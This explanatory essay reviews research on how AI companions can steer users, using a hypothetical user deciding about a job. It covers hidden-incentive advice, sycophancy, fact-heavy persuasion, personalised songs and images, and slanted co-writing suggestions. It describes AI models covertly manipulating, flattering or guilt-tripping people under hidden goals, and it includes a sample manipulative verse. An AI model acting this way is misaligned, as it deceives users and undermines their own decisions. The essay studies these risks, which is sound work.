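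The results were different for health, where 50% of people under non-explicit steering strengthened their preference for the supplement that the model promoted, compared with 58% of those who read the cards. The study had no group that received no persuasion, so this result is not evidence that the model put people off the supplement. The health cards were written as reviews by other users and were unusually persuasive. Participants also found the model less knowledgeable and more repetitive on health than on the other subjects. The researchers suggest that its safety training on health may have made its arguments dull.

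Explicit steering strengthened beliefs in 59% of people in health, 56% in policy and 49% in finance. Finance still has by far the highest odds ratio in the table because the finance cards had so little effect. However, the model flipped beliefs in a higher percentage of people in finance than in health.

Results also differed by country, significantly so in 22 of 24 comparisons of India with the UK or the US. Indian participants were less likely to strengthen their beliefs about policy and health, but more likely to sign up or pay. A company that tests its companion only on British or American users would learn little about its effect on users in India.

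### Why more manipulative cues did not mean more influence

To measure how often the tested model used the eight manipulative cues, the researchers had another language model look for them in the policy conversations. It found at least one cue in 30.3% of replies under explicit steering and in 8.8% under non-explicit steering, when the tested model had only a goal and an instruction not to deceive. Appeals to fear, othering and appeals to guilt were the most common.

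These rates are approximate. The judging model was right about 95% of the time on clear examples, but it matched human raters only 57% of the time on a set of mostly borderline cases. The experts and lay people who rated such cases also often disagreed with each other. Readers may differ, for example, on whether a message is an honest warning or an appeal to fear.

Cues were more than three times as common under explicit steering, but none of the four outcomes in the policy experiments differed significantly between the two kinds of steering. In finance, explicit steering worked better for strengthening beliefs, and in health it worked better on both belief measures. The researchers did not measure cues in finance or health, so they cannot say whether cues caused these differences.

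People were less likely to move towards the model's position in conversations that contained appeals to fear or guilt, but more likely to change their beliefs in conversations that contained othering or cast doubt on their surroundings. People may notice a guilt trip and resist it, or the model may have used fear and guilt mainly on people who were already resisting. The correlations fit either explanation, and the researchers did not correct them for the number of comparisons.

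In both kinds of steering, the model argued for one side, hid its goal, and could choose its facts accordingly. If these shared features caused most of the change, adding guilt and fear would make little difference.

Another problem with using efficacy to measure manipulation is that it counts people who change their minds because of a sound argument the same as people who do so out of exaggerated fear. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge this and call their measure "persuasive efficacy". Under non-explicit steering, about 91% of the policy replies contained none of the eight cues, so ordinary argument may account for much of the effect. Some outcomes, such as a decision to see a financial adviser, might even be good for people. To isolate manipulation, the researchers would have needed another group, in which the model stated its goal openly and argued for it fairly.

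### Hidden incentives in everyday advice

Mara's question about the job is more like those in *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026). In this experiment, 1,035 people in the US and the UK asked GPT-4o for everyday advice, for example about loneliness, investing, or whether to put career before quality of life. In four of the six groups, the model had a hidden incentive and was instructed to use manipulative tactics. In two of these four, the incentive was harmful, such as making the user dependent on the AI, and in the other two it was prosocial. The model had no hidden incentive in the remaining two groups.

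Before and after the conversation, participants rated a statement related to the incentive, such as "Overworking can improve life outcomes". Their ratings moved by about 16 points out of 100 on average, counting movement in either direction and including the groups without a hidden incentive. The typical net change was close to zero. The odds of moving towards the harmful belief were twice as high in the groups where the model had a harmful incentive, which is better evidence of steering than the average movement.

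Shen and colleagues then tested whether existing tools for detecting manipulation could identify the conversations that changed people most. Of nine scores from earlier research, eight had almost no relation to the size of the change. The ninth, a general rating of persuasiveness, had a correlation of only 0.14. Language models that predicted the user's new rating from the conversation did better, with correlations between 0.38 and 0.46, but their predictions were still off by 14 to 17 points on average.

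This agrees with Google DeepMind's result for propensity and efficacy. Shen and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment on financial and emotional decisions, in which a hidden incentive alone was nearly as effective as explicit psychological tactics. A companion could therefore still steer people after its operator removed every guilt trip from its advice. Removing them would still be worthwhile, because a guilt trip can be a process harm even when it doesn't change the user's decision.

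### Advice that takes the user's side

Validation can affect a decision even without a hidden incentive. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when users described deception or illegal acts. In three experiments with 2,405 people, a single conversation with a sycophantic model made participants less willing to take responsibility for a conflict and repair it.

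In a 2025 preprint under the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested this with 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. They chose posts where the community had decided that the writer was at fault. On average, the models said that the writer was not at fault in 51% of these cases.

In one experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in such a conflict and read either a sycophantic reply or one that agreed with the community's verdict. In another, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives over eight rounds with a model that the researchers had made either sycophantic or not. The researchers checked that the sycophantic version endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial models do.

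After the live conversations, people who had talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair things. The effects were larger for imagined conflicts, at 2 points and 1.5 points. In both experiments, people rated the sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality, trusted the model more, and were more willing to use it again.

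The choice of facts may be part of the explanation. The sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or to consider that person's point of view. If Mara had quarrelled with a friend who urged her to take the job, a companion could validate her by not asking why the friend gave that advice.

The preprint's experiments have two weaknesses. Every participant received either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic reply, so the results can't be used to separate the effect of flattery from the effect of candid replies that made people more self-critical. The researchers also measured what people intended to do, not whether they apologised. Still, Cheng and colleagues' experiments are closer to a companion's ordinary advice than the other experiments are, because they tested roughly the amount of agreement people already get from commercial products.

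### Persuading with large numbers of facts

Research on political persuasion gives a better idea of how much a model can achieve with information alone. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 language models on 76,977 people and 707 political issues. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and changing its instructions made it up to 27% more persuasive. Both had larger effects than making the model larger or personalising its arguments. The same methods made the models' claims less accurate.

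The weak result for personalisation is reassuring, but it may not apply to Mara. Much the same facts matter to everyone forming an opinion on a tax or a treaty, but whether she should move depends largely on facts about her own life, and her companion has a year's worth of those.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI models with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal before and after talking to a persuader. Random members of the public moved participants' ratings by 4.7 percentage points, relative to a chat about something else. Elite competitive debaters, who had chosen the issues and prepared for about eight hours, moved them by 8.3 points. The AI models moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

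The models' main advantage seems to have been how much they could write. Their replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the models to roughly human length and speed, the models did no better than debaters who had since received extra coaching. The limit cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across 13 groups of conversations, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%.

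Participants' sense that a persuader had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were inaccurate. This makes it harder to count persuasion by facts as rational persuasion. Few people could examine more than a handful of 37 claims in a conversation of about fifteen minutes. A companion could steer Mara with a long and apparently thorough reply about rents, commuting and pensions just as effectively as with a guilt trip.

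These effects had mostly faded when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. The models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Fading matters less in Mara's case, because the companion's influence only has to last until the employer's deadline. She also talks to the companion most evenings, so it can repeat its advice.

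### Changing a mind and changing what someone does

To get Mara to stay, a companion only has to keep her from accepting the job. It doesn't have to change her opinion of it. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) found in two experiments with 14,779 British adults that measures of belief could miss this kind of influence.

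After talking to an AI model for about seven minutes, participants could sign a real petition on another website with their name and email address. In the first experiment, they were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign than people who had chatted about a neutral subject, and in the second they were 19.7 points more likely.

The researchers varied the model and its instructions, then compared the effects on attitudes and on signing. The versions that most increased support for the petition were not the ones that got the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 versions in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight in the second. With so few versions, a moderate correlation could have gone undetected. But the second experiment also suggests that the two effects have different causes, because instructions to give information about the issue were among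 the best for changing attitudes and the worst for getting signatures. Those instructions still raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 21.2 for helping people plan exactly how they would act and 23.7 for a mixture of all the methods.

Attitudes changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already had. The model got people to act on views they already held. If Mara is already half inclined to stay, her companion could get her to act on that by offering to draft a polite refusal while she is in that mood. Her opinion of the job might not change, in which case a questionnaire about her beliefs would show no effect.

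Facts can still move people to act. In their comparison with human persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues also had a model use facts about what a donation achieves to ask people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The model raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

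### From an assigned goal to a companion's ordinary advice

In all of these experiments except the work on sycophancy, researchers wrote the model's goal themselves. Their results show what a model can do once it has a goal, and so what an operator could achieve by putting one in the hidden instructions. Google DeepMind's non-explicit steering is a good model of this, because an operator might well give its companion a commercial goal, tell it not to lie, and regard the result as honest. The experiments do not show how many companions have such a goal, or whether training on engagement produces one.

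A smaller test by Akbulut and colleagues gives some idea of how a model behaves without one. They had Gemini discuss policy with simulated people, played by another language model. Manipulative cues appeared in 64.5% of replies under explicit steering, 22.3% under non-explicit steering, and 1.9% when the instructions were only to help the person reach a decision. The first two rates are more than double those with real people, so the rate in ordinary advice to real people might be lower than 1.9%. But a companion trained to keep its users might behave differently from a general assistant discussing policy, and the count would again miss selective facts and validation.

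It is also hard to estimate how large these effects would be with companions. Participants were paid to be attentive, which probably made the models more persuasive than they would be in daily life. But they were talking to an unfamiliar model about matters such as a fictitious supplement, with at most a few pounds at stake, whereas Mara has confided in her companion for a year. Akbulut and colleagues say that companionship still needs testing. For ethical reasons, neither they nor Shen and colleagues could expose people to serious harm.

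An experiment of this kind also could not establish that Mara herself had been steered, because experiments compare groups, and a person who turns down a job after biased advice might have turned it down anyway. A more informative study would randomly assign consenting users of a real companion to different versions of it for several months and record what they decided about jobs, money and relationships. Operators such as Meta already test new versions on random groups of users, but they do so to see how much people chat.

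## How stories, images and music can move the person they are made for

Mara then asks her companion for a song about the decision. Advice contains claims that she could check or ask a friend about, but a song can affect her without claiming anything. A verse about the light in her kitchen on a winter evening may make her feel worse about leaving, even though it contains no argument for staying that she could refute.

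Psychologists have several explanations for how stories, images and music move people. Absorption and identification apply mainly to stories, including those told in songs. Vividness, mood and repeated association also apply to pictures and music. Researchers have begun to test AI-generated work, but they mostly ask people how they feel and seldom observe what they do.

### Absorption and identification

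Transportation is the psychological term for becoming absorbed in the world of a story. *Does the Story Matter?* (Devasia, Zhao and Lee, 2025) summarises the theory, which owes much to Melanie Green and Timothy Brock. A story with believable events draws readers in, and they focus on what happens next, which leaves less attention for objections. Michael Slater and Donna Rouner went further and argued that nobody can be fully absorbed in a story and dispute its message at the same time. In one of their experiments, stories persuaded people better than factual arguments did, particularly people who were initially opposed.

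Absorption fails when the story doesn't suit its audience. Devasia and colleagues had 123 people play one of two escape-room games that had the same puzzles but different stories. How far the games drew players in depended partly on their involvement in fan culture and their social media habits. Slater and Rouner's theory is also hard to refute in its strong form, because they can reply that a reader who raises objections was not absorbed enough.

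Identification means that a reader temporarily loses awareness of herself and takes on a character's feelings and viewpoint. She may then feel the character's losses as her own. This requires a character whose position she can adopt, and it fails when the character feels or does something she finds foreign. A song written in Mara's voice has an advantage because the character is meant to be her, but she also knows better than anyone when a line is untrue to her.

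In *Human-AI Narrative Synthesis to Foster Shared Understanding in Civic Decision-Making*, Overney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI-written stories could help people respect views they oppose. They worked with an American school district that was redrawing its school attendance boundaries. Language models combined 2,480 community comments into 124 first-person stories, which people then reviewed and edited.

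The team also ran a preregistered experiment, publishing its hypotheses and planned analysis in advance. The analysis covered 198 parents from across the United States. Each read four pieces, some supporting and some opposing changes to school boundaries to increase diversity. The team randomly assigned whether the pieces were stories built mainly from experiences, stories built mainly from opinions, stories that mixed the two, or lightly edited comments.

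Parents who read about experiences reported more respect for the people behind the stories than those who read opinions (3.72 versus 3.29 on a five-point scale), and more trust (3.64 versus 3.26). But the kind of story made no significant difference to how much parents changed their position on the issue. With only about 50 parents in each group, the experiment could have missed a small effect.

Overney and colleagues' interviews with 21 people from the district suggest why respect did not lead to agreement. Every interviewee related to something in the events of at least one story. But some, especially those with strong opinions, accepted that the events were real and still rejected the conclusion.

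When the researchers told parents in the experiment that AI had written the stories, several were upset and thought less of the stories. This reaction is unlikely to protect Mara, who already knows that AI writes her songs. Knowing that AI wrote an argument also doesn't reliably make it less persuasive. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) found that written policy messages were just as persuasive when labeled as AI-generated.

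A companion can also attach a story to a recommendation. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), narrative explanations made people rely somewhat more on an AI system's predictions but did not make their decisions substantially more accurate.

### Letters from the future

The clearest test of whether a moving, personalised text changes behaviour is a preregistered trial by Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Letters from the Future*. They studied American parents whose youngest child was 15 or under. Every parent received descriptions of two versions of the year 2050, one in which society had acted on climate change and one in which it had done little. Chance decided the form:

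- A factual report in neutral language.
- A letter from an unnamed person living in 2050, written by AI.
- A letter from the parent's own child in 2050, also written by AI. The parent supplied the child's name, age, gender and location, and chose a picture to represent the child.

Parents then rated their support for a package of climate policies. At the end, they could keep a 50-cent bonus or give it to a charity that plants trees. The table shows how each letter compared with the factual report, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

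| Outcome | Letter from a stranger | Letter from own child |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy with people living in 2050 | +0.63 (0.47 to 0.79) | +0.54 (0.37 to 0.71) |
| Support for the policies, on a scale of 1 to 7 | −0.01 (−0.20 to 0.18) | −0.05 (−0.25 to 0.14) |
| Share who donated, in percentage points | +3 (−2 to 9) | +4 (−2 to 10) |
| How likely the good future seemed, on a scale of 1 to 7 | −0.42 (−0.62 to −0.21) | −0.30 (−0.51 to −0.09) |

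The letters clearly increased empathy but had no detectable effect on support or donations. Surprisingly, a letter from the parent's own child did no better than one from a stranger.

One possible explanation is that the letters' effects cancelled out. Parents who felt more empathy also tended to support the policies more, but the letters made the good future seem less likely, and parents who thought it unlikely tended to support the policies less. Powdthavee and colleagues had not planned this last analysis, and they treat it with caution. The letters also left parents no more fearful, hopeful or motivated to act than the report did, and motivation was the feeling most closely tied to support.

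Two limitations affect how much the trial can show about art. Its comparison group read the same scenarios as plain facts, so the results show that the letters worked no better than a report, which doesn't mean they had no effect. The analysis also included only parents who opened both scenarios, which left 659 in the report group but 515 and 480 in the letter groups. The plan was for equal groups of about 1,000, so the letters probably lost more readers. Those who remained may have differed from the parents who read the report, for example in being more patient or more interested in the subject.

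### What vivid detail adds

A vivid description gives people concrete details they can picture, even if only the name of a street. These details can make an event feel closer and more relevant than a general description would, even if they add no new evidence.

In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied this by having participants write stories about their own lives with an AI system's help. The system asked about their circumstances and set up a scene to match. In the first experiment, with 1,007 people, the scene was about cuts to science funding that had delayed the participant's appointment with a medical specialist by 14 months. In the second, with 894 people, it was about a cyberattack on satellites that disrupted an ordinary day. Comparison groups either read an expert-written story on the same issue or used the system to write about something unrelated.

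The personalised stories made both risks feel closer than the expert-written stories did, by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations. If answers follow a bell curve, an effect of that size moves an average person past about 64% of the comparison group. Their effects on policy views differed much more. Compared with the expert-written story, they raised support for science funding by 0.16 standard deviations and for satellite security by 0.54. Compared with unrelated writing, the effect on science funding was 0.10, which could be due to chance.

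The difference may come from how settled people's views already were. Science funding had received about 30 times as much news coverage in the previous two years, and participants' politics explained more of their views on it. Ashkinaze and colleagues did not vary how settled people's views were, so this is a conjecture. If it is right, a vivid song would influence someone like Mara, who has not made up her mind, more than it would influence someone who has.

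Ashkinaze and colleagues also measured absorption separately from how close people felt the risk was to their own lives. People who felt it was close tended to support action on it, and this closeness accounted for most of the personalised stories' measured indirect effect on people's views. Absorption alone accounted for almost none of it. This suggests that a personalised story can persuade by showing people what is at stake for them, without putting them in a trance-like state. It doesn't refute Green and Brock, because the comparison group also read a story and may have been just as absorbed.

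The details that made the stories vivid also gave people reasons to doubt them. In the first experiment, the 14-month wait was among both the most praised and the most criticised features. In the second, the most common complaint was that the stories were implausible. Some people also became so involved in their own predicament that they stopped thinking about the policy. That would be a failure for a campaigner, but not for a companion trying to get Mara to think about her own losses.

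These experiments do not isolate the effect of personalisation. The expert-written story about science funding, for instance, was about a girl whose cancer was cured, so it differed in plot as well as author. The researchers also measured views immediately afterwards and did not track later behaviour.

### Images

A picture can show Mara alone in a bare flat without asserting that she would be lonely there. The largest collection of evidence on such images is *PVP* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025), a dataset for studying personalised visual persuasion. It contains 28,454 images that encourage 596 kinds of behaviour, such as not smoking or not studying all night. Roughly half came from the image generator DALL-E and the rest from a Google image search. The team asked 2,521 people in South Korea to rate, from 0 to 10, how strongly each image motivated them.

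The average rating was 4.65. Images showing the bad feelings a viewer might have without the behaviour scored highest, at 5.83, and images showing other people thinking badly of the viewer scored lowest, at 3.73. If this applies to Mara, a picture of her feeling lonely would move her more than a picture of her friends looking disappointed. The DALL-E images scored slightly higher than those from Google, so generated pictures are at least no worse.

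Kim and colleagues also recorded each rater's personality and values, and trained a model to predict that person's ratings. The correlation between predicted and real ratings was 0.23 without this information and only 0.25 with the most useful questionnaire. The paper reports much higher correlations, up to 0.95, between some traits and some kinds of image, but these must describe averages, because correlations that strong among individuals would have made the ratings easy to predict. Personality questionnaires therefore seem to be a poor guide to which picture will move a particular person. The dataset has nothing comparable to a companion's notes about someone's home and friends.

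The ratings do not show that any image changed what people did. People who already practised the behaviour gave higher scores, averaging 5.0 against 4.3, so a high score may partly reflect agreement. Attitudes predicted action poorly in the petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, and these ratings may do no better. *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025) has a similar limitation. It asked people which they preferred in pairs of complete advertisements, one made by AI and one by humans, but someone can prefer an advertisement without wanting what it is selling.

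None of these studies covers the "selfies" that some companions send, which are generated pictures of the companion's own character. Unlike a picture about smoking, a selfie shows a character the viewer may be attached to. Meta's tests of characters that make images come closest, but Meta measured use, not decisions, and did not separate selfies from other pictures. The effect of a sad-looking selfie on someone who is thinking of leaving is unknown.

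### Music, mood and repetition

Music can affect a choice by changing the mood in which a person makes it. A composer chooses a tempo, harmonies and instruments that tend to produce a certain feeling. If the listener then thinks about a decision, she may mistake that feeling for a reaction to one of the options. A job offer can look bleaker after a mournful song, even if the song has nothing to do with work. The effect should disappear if the mood passes before she decides, or if she realises that the music caused it.

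The two available experiments on AI-generated music test only the first half of this process, from music to feeling. Lecamwasam and Ray Chaudhuri (2025), in *Understanding Listener Perceptions of AI and Human-Composed Music in Emotional Applications*, played four one-minute instrumental pieces to 152 people. Two were calm and two upbeat, with one of each pair from the music generator Suno and the other from a human producer. The same written brief was used for both, and for the calm pieces it asked for music "to eliminate anxiety". The researchers used Suno's first output without editing it.

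The calm AI piece made people feel about as relaxed and peaceful as the human one, but the upbeat AI piece was less successful. Among listeners who did not know which pieces were made by AI, 51% chose the calm AI piece as more effective than the human one, but only 12% chose the upbeat AI piece. The study used only one piece of each kind, so these differences may be due to the particular tunes. One of the two researchers also works for the company that composed the human pieces. The study did not test sad or nostalgic music, which would be more relevant to a song about leaving home.

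In *Perception of AI-Generated Music* (Stammer, Strauss and Knees, 2025), 178 people each rated 18 excerpts from a set of 76 AI-generated tracks. The researchers told some listeners that AI had composed the music and others that it came from film soundtracks. Those told it came from soundtracks liked it more (3.18 against 2.88 out of 5) and rated its emotional intensity higher (28.8 against 23.4 out of 100), but neither difference was significant once the analysis allowed for differences between listeners, including their attitudes to AI. Listeners who viewed AI favourably liked the music more and felt it more strongly, whatever they had been told. If that holds for songs with words, companion users may be an especially receptive audience, since they have chosen to spend time with an AI system.

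The two experiments show that generated music can make people feel something, but they did not test whether that feeling would affect a later decision, such as a choice about a job. Both also used instrumental music. A song with lyrics about the listener's own life could have a stronger effect, or it could just embarrass them.

Repeated association works more slowly. Advertisers repeatedly pair a brand with pleasant music, hoping the brand alone will eventually bring back the feeling. A companion could do the same with the new city by mentioning it only in sad songs. Mara might start to feel uneasy when she hears the city's name, without remembering why. The association can fail if her own experience contradicts it, for instance if she spends a happy weekend there.

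It can also fail through boredom, since something pleasing can lose its appeal when it becomes too predictable, as Arielli (2024) points out in *Made by and for humans?*. An AI companion can get around this by writing a new song every evening while keeping the association the same. Participants in the music experiments heard each piece once or twice, so the experiments provide no evidence about repetition on this scale.

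Arielli also warns that art fitted to one person's taste could create "aesthetic echo chambers", in which people encounter only what they already like. Mara may be the only person who ever hears her song, so there may be nobody else to point out if it is manipulative or mawkish, as listeners can with a popular song.

### Two songs about leaving home

Suppose the companion uses what it has stored about Mara, including her boredom at work and her dread of having to make new friends. It might write this verse for her:

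> I know which stair creaks on the way to my door,
> and I know every hour of my job.
> There's a street I can't picture, with somebody on it
> I might be glad to have met.

Or it might write this one:

> They'll still set your place at the table on Sunday
> and look at the chair when you've gone.
> They sat up with you through the worst of the winter,
> and you'd leave them a key and move on.

Both verses are about home, and a composer could set them to the same melancholy tune. The first expresses her ambivalence by including both her boredom and her attachment. It may move her, but it does so with her own reasons on both sides, and she could still decide either way after hearing it.

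The second verse makes leaving feel like betrayal by putting a real kindness beside her departure, so that the departure looks ungrateful. It does this without stating that her friends would be hurt or that she would be wrong to go, and its account of the winter may be true. But accepting a job breaks no promise to her friends, and nothing she has told the companion suggests that they would feel betrayed. The guilt is therefore undeserved, and the verse fits the working definition of manipulation because it exploits her affection instead of helping her weigh it. Whether emotional force in art is ever illegitimate in itself is a separate moral question.

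The verses also differ in what they make vivid. After a year of conversations, the companion has plenty of detail about Mara's present life and almost none about her possible future one, so any personalised song will tend to make staying more vivid than leaving, even if nobody at the company wants it to. The first verse openly acknowledges that she can't picture the street. The second describes a table, a chair and a key, and leaves out the new city.

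The letters trial is a reason to doubt that the second song would change Mara's decision by itself. If the verse goes too far, she may also reject it, as some participants rejected the 14-month wait. But her situation differs from the trial in ways that could make the song more effective. The parents read once about a national policy, while Mara is undecided about her own life and can replay the song as often as she likes. The song also only has to delay her answer. And if she replies to the employer as soon as the song ends, she will write in whatever mood it has left her.

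## How writing together with an AI system can change the writer's views

The companion can influence Mara in another way when she asks for help with her reply to the employer. She can agree or disagree with the companion's advice and songs, but the letter goes out under her own name. If she accepts a phrase the companion suggests, it becomes something she has said, and she may come to treat it as her own view.

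AI systems help with writing in two main ways. Autocomplete suggests a few words after the cursor, which the writer accepts with a keypress or ignores by continuing to type. A chat assistant more often writes a whole draft for the user to edit. Most experiments on how writers' views change have used autocomplete.

### Self-persuasion and its rivals

Self-persuasion happens when people change their minds by making the case for a view themselves. Psychologists have long studied it by asking people to argue for a position in an essay or a role-play, and they have several explanations. Someone who has to argue for one side looks for points in its favour and neglects the rest. She may also trust an argument more because it seems to be her own. According to Daryl Bem's self-perception theory, people without a firm opinion infer one from their own behaviour. For example, a woman who has written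 three sentences against moving may conclude that she doesn't want to move.

Writing with an AI system could also change people's views for more ordinary reasons. The system's suggestions may contain arguments new to the writer. She may accept suggestions to save effort, without believing them. Or she may not notice that the suggestions all lean one way, and so fail to correct for it.

These explanations predict different results. If new information is responsible, reading the same arguments in a list should change people's minds as much as writing with the AI system does. If people are only saving effort, the system should change what they write but not what they say later in a private survey. If inattention is responsible, people who take their time or know about the system's slant should resist it. If self-persuasion is responsible, writing in favour of a view should change people's minds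 more than reading about it, especially when they regard the words as their own.

### The 2023 experiment

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) ran the first large test, reported in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*. They asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote without help. The others received suggestions from GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, whenever they paused. For half of these people, hidden instructions made the model argue that social media is good for society, and for the other half that it is bad.

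People who received favourable suggestions were about twice as likely as the unaided group to argue that social media is good, and critical suggestions had a similar effect in the other direction. In a survey after the writing task, 45% of those who received favourable suggestions said that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of the unaided group. The two kinds of suggestion had small effects on survey answers, shifting them by 0.22 and 0.19 standard deviations.

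The posts were slanted partly because accepting the model's suggestions saved effort. The slant was strongest among people who finished in under 160 seconds, and about half as strong among those who took four to six minutes. Saved effort does not explain the survey answers well, because the model made no suggestions there, although some people may have wanted their answers to be consistent with what they had just written.

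Jakesch and colleagues also doubted that new information was the main cause. If the model's arguments had gradually convinced people, their posts should have become more slanted from start to finish, but the slant was there from the first sentence. This is weak evidence, since the first suggestion could have contained a new argument.

Few writers noticed the slant in the model's suggestions. Only 10% of those who already agreed with the model thought the suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30% of those who disagreed. Either inattention or self-persuasion could therefore explain the experiment's results.

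### People who accepted none of the suggestions

In March 2026, Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and their colleagues published further experiments in *Science Advances* on several political topics, including the death penalty. PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* reports that slanted suggestions moved people's attitudes by nearly half a point on a five-point scale. The suggestions also had a larger effect than a plain list of the same arguments, which is hard to explain by new information alone. But people may have read the list less carefully because they didn't have to do anything with it.

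Even among the roughly 30% of participants who accepted none of the suggested words, attitudes moved towards the model's side, as Scientific American also reports. These participants had no borrowed sentences to mistake for their own, so accepting a suggestion cannot be necessary for the effect.

Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, offer a plausible explanation for how writing with an AI system can change the writer's views. They had 19 people write about social media with an opinionated assistant, then showed each person a replay of their session and asked what they had been thinking. Suggestions often appeared before people had worked out what they wanted to say. The writers stopped to judge the suggestion and then developed its idea instead of looking for one of their own. They still felt in full control because they could change any of the text.

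Records of 1,291 writing sessions support this account. When a suggestion mentioned a topic, that topic was more likely to appear in the finished essay, even after the researchers allowed for text the writer had accepted directly. If Bhat and colleagues are right, writers persuade themselves, starting from the model's idea. A companion could then influence Mara even with a phrase she rejects.

The assistants in all these experiments were deliberately one-sided, and most ordinary assistants are probably more balanced. But a companion can write much longer passages than autocomplete does, which may give it more influence. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024), a study of gender bias in predictive text, cites earlier research in which paragraph-length suggestions had an especially strong influence on the opinions people expressed.

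### Whether warnings help

Williams-Ceci's team also tried warning people, but the warnings didn't protect them. Science News Explores' *Sneaky* reports that about three quarters of participants found the slanted suggestions "reasonable and balanced".

Inattention remains a possible explanation, even though the warnings failed. Someone can read that an AI system may be biased and still not recognise the bias in a sensible-looking sentence. To test this, researchers would need to check that people had noticed which way the suggestions leaned, and then measure whether their views still changed.

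Specific information about an AI system may work better than a general warning. In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026), people who learned about an AI system's values before writing relied on it less. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports a similar effect in conversation, where ChatGPT was less able to talk people out of misconceptions about economics when they thought it was politically biased. Neither experiment tested whether such information prevents slanted suggestions from changing a writer's views. But telling Mara that the company earns more if she stays would probably help her more than a general notice that AI can make mistakes.

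### Stories about the writer's own life

Mara's letter is about her own life, and her views on the job are less settled than many people's views on the death penalty. Her situation is closer to the experiments by Ashkinaze and colleagues, in which people wrote stories about science cuts or a satellite cyberattack affecting their own lives.

The system, called the As-If Machine, used what participants told it about themselves to write the opening of a story and plan its plot. Participants saw the opening but not the plot. As they continued the story, the system suggested a few words whenever they paused. They wrote for about six minutes in the science experiment and seven in the satellite experiment.

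In the science experiment, 333 people wrote such a story, 331 read an expert-written one, and 343 used the same system to write about something unrelated, either meeting a celebrity or hearing sounds turn into colours. The satellite experiment had 298, 303 and 293 people in these groups, respectively. Ashkinaze and colleagues measured participants' policy views as well as how close the problem felt to them. In the science experiment, participants rated how much American research had benefited them and said what share of federal spending should go to the National Institutes of Health. In the satellite experiment, they answered seven questions about the importance of security, spending on it, and their willingness to oppose cuts.

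The table shows the effect of writing a personalised story in standard deviations, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| | Compared with the expert-written story | Compared with unrelated writing |
|---|---|---|
| Science: closeness | 0.36 (0.22 to 0.49) | 0.80 (0.66 to 0.94) |
| Science: policy views | 0.16 (0.00 to 0.32) | 0.10 (−0.05 to 0.24) |
| Satellites: closeness | 0.38 (0.24 to 0.51) | 0.90 (0.74 to 1.05) |
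| Satellites: policy views | 0.54 (0.39 to 0.69) | 0.67 (0.52 to 0.82) |

In the satellite study, people who wrote a personalised story rated the issue's importance to them at 83 out of 100 on average, compared with 72 for those who read the expert-written story and 69 for those who wrote about something else.

Writing about science funding changed the views of people who knew little about the subject by 0.32 standard deviations compared with the expert-written story, but had almost no effect on everyone else. The pattern for satellite security was similar but less clear. Mara knows her present life well but hardly knows the new city, so a story about being lonely or successful there might influence her more than a story about staying.

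Participants accepted only about 17% of the 23,496 suggestions, and those who accepted more did not change their views more. How much control they felt over the story also made no difference to their views. This is further evidence against the idea that people adopt a view because they accepted sentences expressing it. The results fit the account by Bhat and colleagues better, because participants developed a scenario that the system had set up. The system mostly supplied events and settings, such as a street or a kitchen, and participants added the worry themselves.

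Ashkinaze and colleagues think their system is probably less risky than AI-generated content that people only read, because users write the story themselves and can reject any suggestion. Evidence on autocomplete gives reason to doubt this, since people's attitudes shifted even when they rejected every suggestion. The researchers acknowledge that active writing doesn't remove the risk. They told participants the general scenario in advance, but a company could leave that out and would also control the scenario and how strongly the system steers.

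These experiments do not show how much of the effect came from writing together, because no group wrote a personalised story without suggestions and no group read a personalised story written by someone else. Ashkinaze and colleagues and Jakesch and colleagues both measured opinions only in the same session as the writing, so it is unknown whether views picked up this way last until the next day.

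### What readers think the writer believes

Writing with an AI system can also mislead readers. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues studied this with 2,939 British writers in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (2026). In the main experiment, 1,501 people gave their opinions on political proposals as a rating, bullet points and a full paragraph. An AI model used one of these to write a paragraph, which the writers edited until it reflected their opinion.

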